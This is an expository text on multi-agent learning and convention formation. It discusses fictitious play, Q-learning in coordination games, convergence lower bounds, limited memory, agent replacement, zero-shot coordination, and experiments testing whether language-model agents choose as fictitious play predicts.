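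In a game with two equally good conventions worth 10, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners, averaged over 100 trials, although they have more information. Claus and Boutilier's explanation is that a joint-action learner averages its detailed estimates over its beliefs before it chooses, which gives it roughly the number that an independent learner already has.

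In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials of joint-action learners at each of several penalties. The more severe the penalty, the less often the pair reached a payoff of 10, and they describe convergence to 2 as virtually assured when k is −100. Independent learners showed the same general pattern. In the climbing game, the learners moved from a payoff of 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed there, as the fictitious players above do. Claus and Boutilier also argue that under suitable conditions, including exploration that fades but never stops entirely, both kinds of learner will almost surely converge to a pure equilibrium, though, as with fictitious play, not necessarily the best one.

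The outcome depends on how exploration fades as well as on the payoffs. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tuned the exploration schedule for the best results and ran 500 trials per game. Ordinary independent Q-learners then found a best joint action in 97% of trials of the penalty game with k = −100, but in only 16% of trials of the climbing game. Changing one setting of the schedule could turn success into failure. Learners that explore can therefore avoid poor conventions, but this takes tuning that a designer may not know how to do in advance.

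More powerful learning methods don't remove the problem. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods that train neural networks by making well-rewarded actions more likely. In the climbing game, two of them earned an average of 7 per round and the third earned 6. In the penalty game, all three earned 10 when there was no penalty, but only 2 at every penalty from −25 to −100. Two other methods, designed to explore more widely, also ended at 7 in the climbing game and 2 in the penalty game.

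Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its results with partners that have not yet learned their part, so an action that would be excellent with the right partner looks terrible. More exploration can make this worse, because an exploring partner is more likely to cause the penalty.

### Optimistic exploration

Claus and Boutilier's remedy is to let agents give some weight to what an action could earn if the partner cooperated. They tested three such rules in the penalty game with k at −10. The table shows the value each rule gives an action when the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to choose any of the three layouts.

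| Rule | X or Y | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: expected score | 0 | 0.67 |
| Optimistic: best possible score | 10 | 2 |
| Weighted: best possible score × chance that the partner makes it possible | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Combined: average of best possible and expected scores | 5 | 1.33 |

With the ordinary rule, pairs sometimes settled on a score of 10 and sometimes on 2. The purely optimistic rule did badly because it gives X and Y the same value whatever the partner has been doing, so the agents could not coordinate on one of them. Two agents choosing between X and Y by coin toss would score 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of 0. The weighted rule avoids this by taking the partner's record into account, and pairs using it reached 10 every time. Pairs using the combined rule also reached 10 every time, and they scored better along the way.

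These were preliminary experiments with a mild penalty, and the combined rule needs tuning to the game. If k were −100, averaging the two scores equally would give −10 for a new layout, and an agent with even beliefs would again prefer the old one. It would prefer a new layout only if the best possible score had a weight of at least 0.79.

Later methods make the learning itself optimistic. In distributed Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues also tested, an agent raises its estimate of an action after a good result but never lowers it after a bad one. These agents reached a best joint action in every trial of both games. Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks by having each agent ignore results worse than it expected. Their agents earned 11 per round in the climbing game and 10 in every version of the penalty game.

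Optimism can fail when scores are partly random, because an agent that remembers only its best results can't tell a lucky score from a good action. When Matignon and colleagues replaced the certain 7 in the climbing game with a random score that averaged 7, the success rate of distributed Q-learning fell from 100% to 7%. Less optimistic methods succeeded 82% and 100% of the time, but no method they tested was reliable when every score was random. A coding team whose test suite sometimes fails for no reason would face the same difficulty.

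Teams of optimistic agents can avoid a poor convention without central control. But they do so by departing from the best-response rule, so their successes aren't evidence against the claim that fictitious play can hold a team to a poor convention.

### A slow route to the only equilibrium

In the examples so far, the agents stopped at a poor equilibrium. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) shows that fictitious play can also keep a team below its best score for a very long time when the game's only equilibrium is the best joint choice. The paper's game for two agents with four actions each is below.

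| | Agent 2: 1 | Agent 2: 2 | Agent 2: 3 | Agent 2: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 1: 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 1: 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores from 1 to 7 form a spiral that starts in the bottom left corner and ends at 7. From each cell before the 7, one agent can raise the score by 1 by changing its action, and no other change by a single agent raises it. If the agents start at the score of 1 with no false counts, they visit all seven cells in order. The table shows how many rounds they spend in each cell for each way of breaking ties.

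| Joint choice (agent 1, agent 2) | Score | Rounds if ties favour the new action | Rounds if ties favour the old action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 4 | 15 | 28 |
| 3, 2 | 5 | 76 | 141 |
| 2, 2 | 6 | 455 | 846 |
| 2, 3 | 7 | from round 553 | from round 1,026 |

In their own run, which broke some ties each way, Panageas and colleagues found that the agents reached the best cell in round 990.

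The agents spend over four fifths of the rounds before that at a score of 6, although agent 2 could raise it to 7 by switching from action 2 to action 3. It doesn't switch because it is responding to agent 1's whole record. Suppose ties favour the new action. When the agents reach 6, agent 1 has played its action 3 for 91 rounds. Against that action, agent 2's action 2 earns 5 and its action 3 earns nothing. Over the whole record, agent 2's action 2 would have earned 455 points and its action 3 none. Each further round reduces this lead by one point, so the switch takes 455 rounds. The joint choice they repeat in those rounds isn't an equilibrium, though an observer who saw it hundreds of times might take it for a convention.

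Each stretch is roughly as long as the previous one multiplied by its own score, so the stretch at 6 is about six times as long as the stretch at 5. Panageas and colleagues extend the spiral to any even number of actions n. They prove that, however the agents break ties, the time to reach equilibrium from the corner grows at least in proportion to 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, which is faster than exponential. If ties favour the new action, the agents first reach the best cell after about 550 rounds with four actions, 2.55 million with six and 59 billion with eight.

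This is compatible with Swenson and Kar's result that a continuous version of fictitious play converges quickly. Time in that version corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so 552 rounds take about 6.3 units of time and 2.55 million take about 14.8. A team has to play every round, so convergence that is quick in continuous time can still be slow for the team.

How much the delay lowers a team's average score depends on how long the team runs. In the four-action game, the agents average about 5.8 before they reach 7, so they lose less than a fifth of what they could have scored in that time. In the six-action game, where the best score is 11, a team that stopped after 3,000 rounds would never have scored more than 7.

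The delay also depends on where the agents start. If they begin the four-action game with one false count for each action, they choose the cell worth 6 in round 1 and reach 7 by round 6 at the latest. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show that starting evenly doesn't always avoid the delay for a related family of learners, which randomise over their actions and favour those that would have earned most so far. They add a row and a column with large penalties, which drive learners that start with equal probabilities on all actions to the outer end of the spiral. These learners again take exponential time or longer to get near equilibrium, even if they take turns.

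With more agents, fictitious play can take very long to reach equilibrium even if each agent has only two actions. Suppose three agents choose between A and B, and the team scores 1 for AAA, 2 for AAB, 3 for ABB, 4 for BBB, 5 for BBA and 0 for anything else. From each outcome on this path from AAA to BBA except the last, exactly one agent can raise the score by changing its action alone, which moves the team to the next outcome. With n agents, such a path can include a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ joint choices. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to prove that fictitious play starting at the beginning of the path needs at least (C·2ⁿ)! rounds to reach equilibrium, where C is a positive constant.

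These cases show that a shared payoff doesn't guarantee that a team will reach equilibrium in a practical amount of time. But the researchers constructed them as worst cases, and nothing in them suggests that ordinary team tasks have long spirals of this kind.

### Whether randomness finds the best equilibrium

Randomised versions of fictitious play can find a pure equilibrium in finite time, but it need not be the best one. In *Monte Carlo fictitious play for finding pure Nash equilibria*, Kiatsupaibul, Pedrielli and colleagues study a version in which each agent responds to one action drawn at random from each partner's record, instead of to the whole record. They prove that this version finds a pure equilibrium in finite time with probability one in games where the agents score only if they all match, such as the format game. If the first draw is CSV for both agents, both respond with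 CSV, their records contain nothing else, and they choose CSV forever. Whether this version always finds a pure equilibrium in other games with identical payoffs is an open question.

To do better, they convert the game into a tree in which agent 1 chooses first and a different stand-in for agent 2 responds to each possible choice. In the format game, one stand-in responds to JSON and another to CSV. While agent 1 is choosing CSV, the stand-in that responds to JSON has no effect on the score, so all its actions are tied and it picks one at random. Eventually agent 1 considers JSON when that stand-in has also picked JSON, and finds that switching would raise the score from 1 to 2.

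Kiatsupaibul and colleagues prove that this version finds a pure equilibrium in finite time with probability one in every game with identical payoffs. If it keeps running after the first one, it will also find the best equilibrium with probability one. However, it has no practical way to identify the best equilibrium, so it can't determine when to stop.

The guarantee on speed is also weak. With n agents and up to m actions each, the proof shows only that each iteration has at least a 1/mⁿ chance of drawing a best joint choice, which is no better than picking joint choices at random. In an experiment with five agents and two actions each, the tree version needed about 189 evaluations of the score on average to find its first equilibrium, while a version of fictitious play with limited memory and inertia needed about 960 to 1,210. But checking all of that game's joint choices would have taken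 only 32 evaluations. The method is meant for larger games, where checking them all is impractical.

It also requires a central coordinator to send the random draws to all the agents, so it is closer to a search procedure than to how separate agents learn from one another. The coordinator could also store the best joint choice found so far and tell every agent to use it. Agents that only respond to each other's past actions have no equivalent way to leave a poor convention together.

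## The case that the theorems do not apply to agents that keep changing

Both views so far assume that a team converges, and they differ over whether this is good for it. A third view questions that assumption because real teams of AI agents have limited memory, and their operators swap models, revise tests and bring in new partners. If these changes come often enough, the team is always near the start of a run, and the theorems describe only how a run ends.

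### The stationarity assumption and the shrinking step

Fictitious play assumes that partners' strategies stay fixed, which is false when the partners are learning too. Q-learning has the same problem, because the usual guarantee that an agent's estimates converge no longer holds when its partners' learning keeps changing its environment. Claus and Boutilier, who raise this problem, add that simple Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles.

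Full recall makes the false assumption closer to true as a run goes on. After 1,000 rounds, ten more can change a partner's frequencies by at most one percentage point, so the frequencies look almost fixed even if the partner is still switching actions. The convergence proof depends on this slowdown because it requires a finite total for the corrections it makes for agents moving at the same time. Those corrections have a weight of 1/(t + 1)² in round t.

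The price is slow adaptation. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011), in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, point out that an agent that weights all observations equally adapts poorly when a partner changes its strategy. One alternative is geometric fictitious play, which uses a constant step z between 0 and 1:

new belief = (1 − z) × old belief + z × latest observation

The latest observation is 1 if the partner took the action in question and 0 if it did not. When z is 0.1, the latest observation has a weight of one tenth, however long the agents have played.

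The proof then fails, because the corrections have a weight of z² in every round and their total can grow without limit. Suppose JSON and CSV are equally good, a match scores 1, and two agents with a constant step z of 0.1 start with beliefs in JSON of 0.4 and 0.6. They choose different formats in every round. Their beliefs never converge but end up jumping between 0.474 and 0.526, and each agent's gain from best-responding stays near 0.028. With full recall, a similar pair also mismatches forever, but its gains vanish and its beliefs converge.

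### Agents that remember only recent rounds

An agent whose notes cover only its last k jobs best-responds to how often its partner chose each action in those jobs. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner) proves that for every k, there are games in which two such agents may never match.

In the construction, the agents prefer different conventions. For example, a match on JSON might be worth 3 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, with the payoffs reversed for CSV and a miss worth nothing. Each agent gives up its favourite format only if it thinks the chance that its partner will choose the other one is above three quarters. With a window of three rounds, its partner must have chosen the other format in all three.

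| Round | Agent 2's last three choices | Agent 1's last three choices | Agent 1 now chooses | Agent 2 now chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSV, CSV, CSV | JSON, JSON, JSON | CSV | JSON |
| 2 | CSV, CSV, JSON | JSON, JSON, CSV | JSON | CSV |
| 3 | CSV, JSON, CSV | JSON, CSV, JSON | JSON | CSV |
| 4 | JSON, CSV, CSV | CSV, JSON, JSON | JSON | CSV |
| 5 | CSV, CSV, CSV | JSON, JSON, JSON | CSV | JSON |

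Both agents give way in round 1, so they fail to coordinate. Each then remembers its partner giving way once, and insists on its own favourite for three rounds, until round 1 drops out of its memory window. Both then give way again. With a window of k rounds, both agents insist for k rounds and give way for one, so the cycle lasts k + 1 rounds.

This doesn't carry over directly to a team with one score. Let a₁ and b₁ be agent 1's payoffs from matching on JSON and on CSV, and let a₂ and b₂ be agent 2's. The cycle requires

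a₁/b₁ > k − 1 and b₂/a₂ > k − 1

If the payoffs are shared, a₁ = a₂ = a and b₁ = b₂ = b, so both a/b and b/a must exceed k − 1. For k of 2 or more, both sides are positive, and multiplying the inequalities gives 1 > (k − 1)², which is false, so k must be 1. Sela and Herreiner give a second condition, under which both ratios lie between the same two whole numbers, s and s + 1, with s at least 1. Shared payoffs can't meet this condition, because a/b and b/a cannot both be above 1.

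When k is 1, each agent copies its partner's last choice. If the two agents ever choose different formats, they then swap formats forever, even if matching on JSON scores 2 and matching on CSV scores 1.

It would be wrong to conclude that a team with one score is safe with any longer window. Two agents can also miss by alternating between the formats. If k is odd, the window of an agent whose partner alternates contains either (k + 1)/2 or (k − 1)/2 choices of JSON. The alternation continues if an agent that remembers the smaller number still prefers CSV. If JSON is the better format, this requires

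a/b < (k + 1)/(k − 1)

With a window of three, the pair can therefore miss forever if JSON scores 1.5 and CSV scores 1. In the original format game the ratio is exactly 2, which produces a tie, and breaking it at random soon ends the misses. If one format is better, a window of even length also ends the misses, because the agents must pass through an even split, at which both choose the better format.

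Sela and Herreiner's cycle itself can return when some mismatches are worse than others. Suppose a converter lets the reader use CSV when the writer produces JSON, but the reader can't use JSON when the writer produces CSV. Each cell shows the score that both agents receive.

| | Reader: JSON | Reader: CSV |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: JSON | 12 | 9 |
| Writer: CSV | 0 | 11 |

When each agent believes the other is equally likely to choose either format, the writer chooses JSON and the reader chooses CSV, for a score of 9. The writer will switch to CSV only if it believes the probability that the reader will choose CSV is above 6/7, and the reader will switch to JSON only if it believes the probability that the writer will choose JSON is above 11/14. If both agents remember only the last three rounds and have no false counts, they fall into the four-round cycle in the table above. They score 9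 three times and then 0, an average of 6.75, although they would score 12 if both chose JSON. If they remembered every round, they would both choose JSON from round 6 onwards. Limited recall can therefore stop a team with a truly shared score from ever reaching a convention.

One agent with full recall can be enough to prevent this. Sela and Herreiner prove that, with probability one, such an agent and a partner with any window eventually match in every round. In the alternating example with scores of 1.5 and 1, suppose agent 1 has chosen CSV, JSON, CSV and agent 2 has chosen JSON, CSV, JSON. In the next round they miss again, with agent 1 on JSON and agent 2 on CSV. If agent 1 remembered only the last three rounds, it would see one JSON in three and return to CSV. Because it remembers all four, it sees two JSONs in four, stays with JSON and matches agent 2. When the formats are equally good,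 however, half counts can keep the pair missing forever, as they can with two full-recall agents.

A short window also makes an agent overreact to partners that explore. Matignon and colleagues note that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents that each explore 5% of the time, at least one explores in about 40% of rounds. Partners that adapt quickly respond to an exploratory action as if the agent had changed its strategy, and their responses then disturb the other agents.

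Limited recall weakens the theorem's guarantee that a team will reach equilibrium, but it doesn't undo a convention once a team has one. A matched round adds the matching action to each agent's memory window and removes at most one earlier instance of it, so the best response stays the same unless there is a tie.

### Replacing one agent

Suppose two agents in the original format game have matched for 100 rounds, and then an operator replaces agent 2 with a new model that cannot read its predecessor's notes. Agent 1 keeps its record. Whether the pair returns to its convention depends on which agent switches formats first.

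The table shows how many misses in a row it takes to move agent 1 off the old convention.

| Old convention | Agent 1 remembers all 100 rounds | Agent 1 remembers the last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 201 | 7 |
| CSV | 51 | 4 |

A newcomer with little prior leaning adopts its partner's format long before that. If it starts with false counts of one half for each format, it chooses JSON first. If the old convention was JSON, the pair never misses. If it was CSV, the pair misses once, the newcomer's belief in JSON falls to 0.25, and it joins agent 1 on CSV. Even a newcomer that starts with counts of 1 for JSON and 4.5 for CSV joins a JSON partner after two misses. Replacing one agent at a time therefore tends to preserve a convention, including a poor one.

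The outcome changes if the newcomer has a strong habit. Suppose it starts with 30 false counts for JSON and none for CSV, and agent 1 has 100 rounds of CSV on record. The newcomer would switch to CSV only after 61 misses, but agent 1 switches to JSON after 51, so both end up on JSON. The team loses 51 points during the misses and recovers them over the next 51 rounds, because it now scores 2 per round instead of 1. A habit can also move the team to the lower-scoring format. If a newcomer had 15 false counts for CSV, a JSON partner with a ten-round window would switch to CSV after seven misses. With all 100 rounds on record, the same partner would stay on JSON, and the newcomer would switch to JSON after eight misses.

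If the operator replaces both agents at once, the old convention has no influence on what follows. The new pair might have the starting counts that led to CSV earlier. A team that had scored 2 for a hundred rounds would then score 0 once and 1 from then on. The theorem applies to both runs, but an analyst who knew only the first couldn't have forecast the second.

### When the payoffs change

Suppose the pair has chosen JSON for 100 rounds when a revised test suite reverses the scores, so that a match on JSON is now worth 1 and a match on CSV is worth 2. Both agents know this, but neither switches, because each expects its partner to keep choosing JSON. Against that partner, JSON scores 1 and CSV scores 0, and CSV would still score 0 if a match on it were worth 1,000. The pair therefore keeps a convention that was good but is now poor, however long the agents' memories are.

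How much an agent remembers affects how quickly it adapts when its partner changes. If the operator sets agent 2 to use CSV from now on, agent 1 should follow, but it will switch only when it remembers more than half as many CSV rounds as JSON rounds. That takes 51 rounds with full recall and four with a window of ten. At these payoffs, the delay with full recall is about half the length of the history, so a team that had worked together for 10,000 rounds would fail to coordinate about 5,000 times.

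Agents that must learn the payoffs face a further delay. Suppose an action has earned 2 in each of 100 rounds and then starts to earn nothing, while another action would earn 1 whatever the partner did. An agent that judges actions by their average reward will repeat the first action 100 more times before its average falls to 1. A Q-learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward will switch after seven rounds.

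Choosing how much an agent should forget is difficult without knowing how often its partners will change. Smyrnakis and Leslie let each agent adjust its rate of forgetting as it plays. In every round, the agent multiplies its old counts of the partner's actions by a factor λ, then moves λ in the direction that would have made the partner's latest action seem more likely. They tested the method on a simulated partner that took one action for 250 rounds, another for 500 and then the first again for 250. An agent with full recall would have expected the wrong action in half of the 1,000 rounds. The adaptive agent tracked both switches when λ started between 0.55 and 0.9. When λ started at 0.95, it rose to 1 during the 500-round stretch, so the agent stopped forgetting and missed the second switch.

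### Partners that have never met

Researchers who study zero-shot coordination look at the most abrupt kind of change, where agents trained separately by different groups must work together the first time they meet. The standard way to train a team is self-play, where an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The usual test compares an agent's score with its own training partner to its score with a partner from a separate training run.

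*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Separate self-play runs settle on different levers among the nine, and two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random average only 0.11. The lever worth 0.9 is the better choice because it's the only one that both can single out. Other-play trains agents to find such choices by randomly relabelling the game's interchangeable parts, separately for each partner, so that a convention based on arbitrary labels gives no advantage in training.

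They also tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints. The top score is 25. The table shows average scores for twelve agents per method.

| Training method | With own training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting card status | 24.09 | 17.65 |
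| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had all converged to excellent but incompatible conventions. One agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, and another took the same hint to mean that it should play its second. Off-belief learning, a later method, trains agents not to read conventions into their partners' moves. It nearly closed the gap between scores with training partners and scores with others, but its agents scored lower with their training partners than other-play agents did. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports scores of 20.52 with training partners and 20.41 with others, against 23.98 and 17.36 for other-play.

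More recent work suggests that separately trained agents can be compatible if their designers agree on how to train them. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that if training rewards randomness strongly enough, a basic learning method reaches the same joint strategy from every starting point. In the format game, for example, if the agents choose as Swenson and Poor's noisy players do, a noise level λ of 0.25 leaves one resting point near each convention, but a λ of 1 leaves only one, where both agents choose JSON about 80% of the time. Their average score there is only 1.33, but it rises to 2 if they then drop the randomness and always take the action they favour. The same approach produced what was then the best Hanabi score between separately trained agents, though the paper gives examples of games where it cannot find the best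 compatible strategy.

Using the same training method seems to matter more than using the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained other-play agents with 22 variants of the same program, kept the 11 variants that played well with their own partners, and mixed them. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 together, and separately trained agents from the same variant averaged 4.89. They tested only one game and one training method. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) also suggests that self-play agents aren't always brittle. In another environment, agents trained independently, without any special method, coped with new teammates about as well as agents trained with a rotating cast of partners.

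Language models have the same difficulty even though they share a language. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player, Alice, sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob without losing points by leaving a light on or off. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a correct guess and loses them 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a score of 5. Without an agreed code, that is the best they can do. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it scored well when paired with itself, but GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog and considered that reading natural. Mixed pairs scored well below 5.

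Changes that did not affect the payoffs also altered the models' choices. GPT models revealed the animal more often when the signals were a red and a blue light instead of a light switched on or off, and translating the instructions into German changed what other models did. When the prompt described GPT-5.2's partner as an identical copy, GPT-5.2 went from revealing the animal in about 75% of games to 5%, and left the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. An upgrade can therefore shift a team's starting point even if the task stays the same.

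Hayler and colleagues found a partial remedy. In the prompt, they gave the agents a short set of shared principles for avoiding conventions that could be swapped for an equivalent one. The models then consistently took the safe 5 points, but the principles also kept them from forming a convention in games where they could have built one as they played.

Letting agents talk doesn't remove the problem either. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two agents a map of the same maze with half the cells hidden and let them discuss the route for up to 50 turns. They tested 32 models, and nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps. In one failed game between two copies of Grok 3, one gave each position as row then column, and the other read it as column then row. Much of the gap closed when a stronger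 model opened the conversation before a weaker one took over.

These experiments support the claim that conventions are specific to a team, so an analyst can't predict a mixed team's first rounds from how its members play with their usual partners. They are weaker evidence against convergence, because most of them give the partners no chance to learn from repeated games. In the format game, two agents that had never played together would coordinate after a few misses. In Hanabi, a convention is a whole strategy with too many parts to count one by one, so agents that learned only by fictitious play might need far more games than the team will ever play.

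### Convergence with fading memory

The main reply to this view is that a team can still settle when its memory fades, provided that its agents don't all switch at once. Castiglione and Arslan prove this for agents with a shared payoff, a constant step and inertia, as described in the case for predictability. Whatever the agents have seen so far, there is some chance that inertia makes them repeat their current actions until they all firmly expect those actions. If one agent can then do better, there is some chance that it switches while the others stay put. Each such switch raises the shared payoff, so the team can't return to an earlier outcome in this sequence, and the switches must run out. The whole sequence has at least some fixed probability of happening from any point, so it eventually happens.

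Inertia ends the cycle in the converter game, as it ends repeated misses in the format game, because eventually only one agent switches. The pair then stays on JSON, which scores 12, or on CSV, which scores 11.

The theorem still assumes one game and one set of agents, so it describes a changing team only between changes. Its usefulness then depends on how quickly the team settles and how often it changes. A team that settles within ten rounds and changes models every thousand spends nearly all its time at an equilibrium, but a team that gets a new partner every five rounds may spend most of its time failing to coordinate.

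Forgetting can also raise a team's score. Smyrnakis and Leslie tested a three-agent version of the climbing game with one shared score, in which the only equilibrium is worth 100 but the agents must pass through a long series of worse outcomes to reach it. Over 1,000 rounds, the average score was 70.3 for agents with full recall, 91.7 for agents with a constant step, and 95.3 for agents that adjusted their own forgetting. All three chose with the same amount of randomness. The agents with full recall had still not reached the equilibrium by the end because, as in the spiral game, they were responding to actions their partners had abandoned long before.

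That game has no poor convention to escape from, but forgetting can also help agents escape one if they sometimes slip. Suppose two agents with a ten-round window have settled on CSV in the original format game, and agent 2 slips and chooses JSON four times in a row. Agent 1 then switches to JSON for long enough that agent 2 also sees four JSONs, and both then choose JSON. With 100 rounds of CSV on record, four slips would not change agent 1's choice. If an agent slips independently in 5% of rounds, the chance of at least four slips in a given ten rounds is about one in a thousand. An agent would leave JSON only after seeing at least seven slips in ten rounds, which has a chance of about one in 12 million.

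## Do language-model agents choose as fictitious play says?

All three views depend on how agents choose. If agents count their partners' past actions and best-respond to the counts, the forecasts in the earlier sections apply to them, both reassuring and worrying. If they choose in some other way, the theorems support neither kind of forecast. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran the most direct test so far, fitting fictitious play to language models' choices in a coordination game.

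### Sixteen agents and ten letters

Sixteen agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, play the game on a network where each agent has three neighbours. In each round, the program picks one link at random, and the two agents on it each choose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, with its own letter, its partner's letter and whether they matched. The list doesn't identify the partner, so an agent can form beliefs only about its neighbours as a group.

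Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used eight networks and three recall windows, and ran each of the 24 combinations 18 times, for a total of 432 runs. Each run lasted 1,600 rounds, and each agent played about 200 times in each run. They also checked the model for bias toward any letter, and its choices over 2,000 prompts with no history were close to uniform.

### Beliefs or rewards

For each choice, the researchers worked out what two rules would have predicted from the same history. Under fictitious play, the value of a letter is

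100b − 50(1 − b)

where b is the share of remembered interactions in which the partner chose that letter. The reward-based rule instead gives each letter the average payoff that the agent itself earned from it within the window, or 0 if the agent has not tried it. Each rule then predicts a letter with a probability proportional to exp(value/τ). This is the same form of noise as in Swenson and Poor's version of fictitious play, and the researchers fitted τ separately for each run.

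Suppose an agent with a window of two chose M and then P, and its partners chose Y both times. The table shows the predictions when τ is 25.

| Letter | Value under fictitious play | Probability | Value under the reward-based rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 100 | 98% | 0 | 12% |
| M, P | −50 | 0.2% each | −50 | 1.6% each |
| The other seven | −50 | 0.2% each | 0 | 12% each |

Fictitious play predicts almost with certainty that the agent will now choose Y, while the reward-based rule ranks Y no higher than seven other letters. A fictitious player learns from its partners' choices, so it can switch directly to a letter it has never tried.

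The two rules did about equally well on a lenient test, which counts a prediction as correct if the agent's letter is among the rule's highest-valued letters. In the example, the reward-based rule would pass this test whichever of eight letters the agent chose. A stricter test uses the probability each rule assigned to the letter the agent chose. On that test, fictitious play fitted better at every window length, with the largest advantage at a window of two. The rules make nearly the same predictions once neighbours have agreed on a letter, so it is mainly the earlier choices that help distinguish them. Both rules did much better than chance while many letters were still in use.

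Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. These were single decisions, though, and small differences could add up over a whole run.

### What memory and the network change

Four of the networks are "decentralised", with short paths between agents and few tight clusters. The other four are "centralised", which here means they have longer paths, more clustering and a few agents that connect separate groups.

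| Network | Recall window | Matches in the last 50 rounds | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 91.5% | 482 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 5 | 90.6% | 284 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use never again rises more than half a letter above its final level, which can be well above one. Longer windows left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more letters than decentralised ones. The centralised runs that settled in 190 rounds, after about 24 plays per agent, had mostly settled on different letters in different neighbourhoods.

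Fictitious play can explain why such a split lasts. Suppose two of an agent's neighbours always choose P and the third always chooses Q. The expected score is 50 for P and 0 for Q, so the agent stays with P and fails to match whenever it meets the third neighbour. If every member of a cluster has at least two neighbours inside it, no member gains by switching letters. Matching on any of the ten letters gives the same score, so no letter is worse than another, but a split population is still a poor equilibrium. At a match rate of 85.2%, each agent in a pair averages about 78 points per round out of a possible 100.

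The rule may also explain why short memories help. The agent with two neighbours on P and one on Q will sometimes meet the neighbour on Q several times in a row. If it breaks ties at random, it will choose Q about 33% of the time with a window of two, but only about 14% with a window of ten. Boundaries between letters therefore move more easily when memories are short, and a letter can lose users until it disappears. In clustered networks, the same frequent switching may delay settling. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that agents there remember too little to settle on a local letter while their neighbours send conflicting signals. In all eight networks, agents that acted as bridges matched less often than the others, and the gap was smallest with a window of two.

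These results give some support to both views that rely on convergence. The agents' choices are regular enough to forecast, and the runs settle. But with longer memories, the runs often settle where no agent can improve the outcome by changing only its own letter.

### What the fit leaves open

The rule that fitted these choices uses a short window of history and includes random error, so it isn't Brown's process, and the theorems for full recall don't cover it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an older model, and it had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. A model that reasoned first might have taken into account how its partners would react to its choice. The prompt may also have encouraged the result, since instructing each agent to use its history to decide which letter was "most likely to result in a success" is close to instructing it to follow fictitious play.

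A more basic problem with applying the result to good and bad conventions is that the ten-letter game can't distinguish a fictitious player from an agent that copies the majority and ignores payoffs. Every match in that game pays the same, so the best response is always the letter that partners have chosen most often, and both agents make the same choices. They differ only when conventions differ in value. In the original format game, a fictitious player whose partner chose JSON in four of the last ten rounds will choose JSON, because 0.4 is above the threshold of one third, while a majority copier will choose CSV. Teams of majority copiers would therefore settle on the poorer format from more starting points.

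Agents might follow rules other than these two. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) also describes experience-weighted attraction, which combines reward-based learning with fictitious play. It uses both the payoffs the agent received and those that other actions would have earned. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't fit this rule, or any rule that gives recent rounds more weight within the window.

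### Beliefs that don't reach the action

Researchers can test separately whether models weigh their beliefs by the payoffs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did so in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Each model played games with two actions and random payoffs against an opponent that drew its actions from a fixed distribution, so the stationarity assumption was true. Just before each choice, a linear decoder estimated the opponent's distribution from the model's activations. The researchers could then compare the model's choice with the best response to that estimate.

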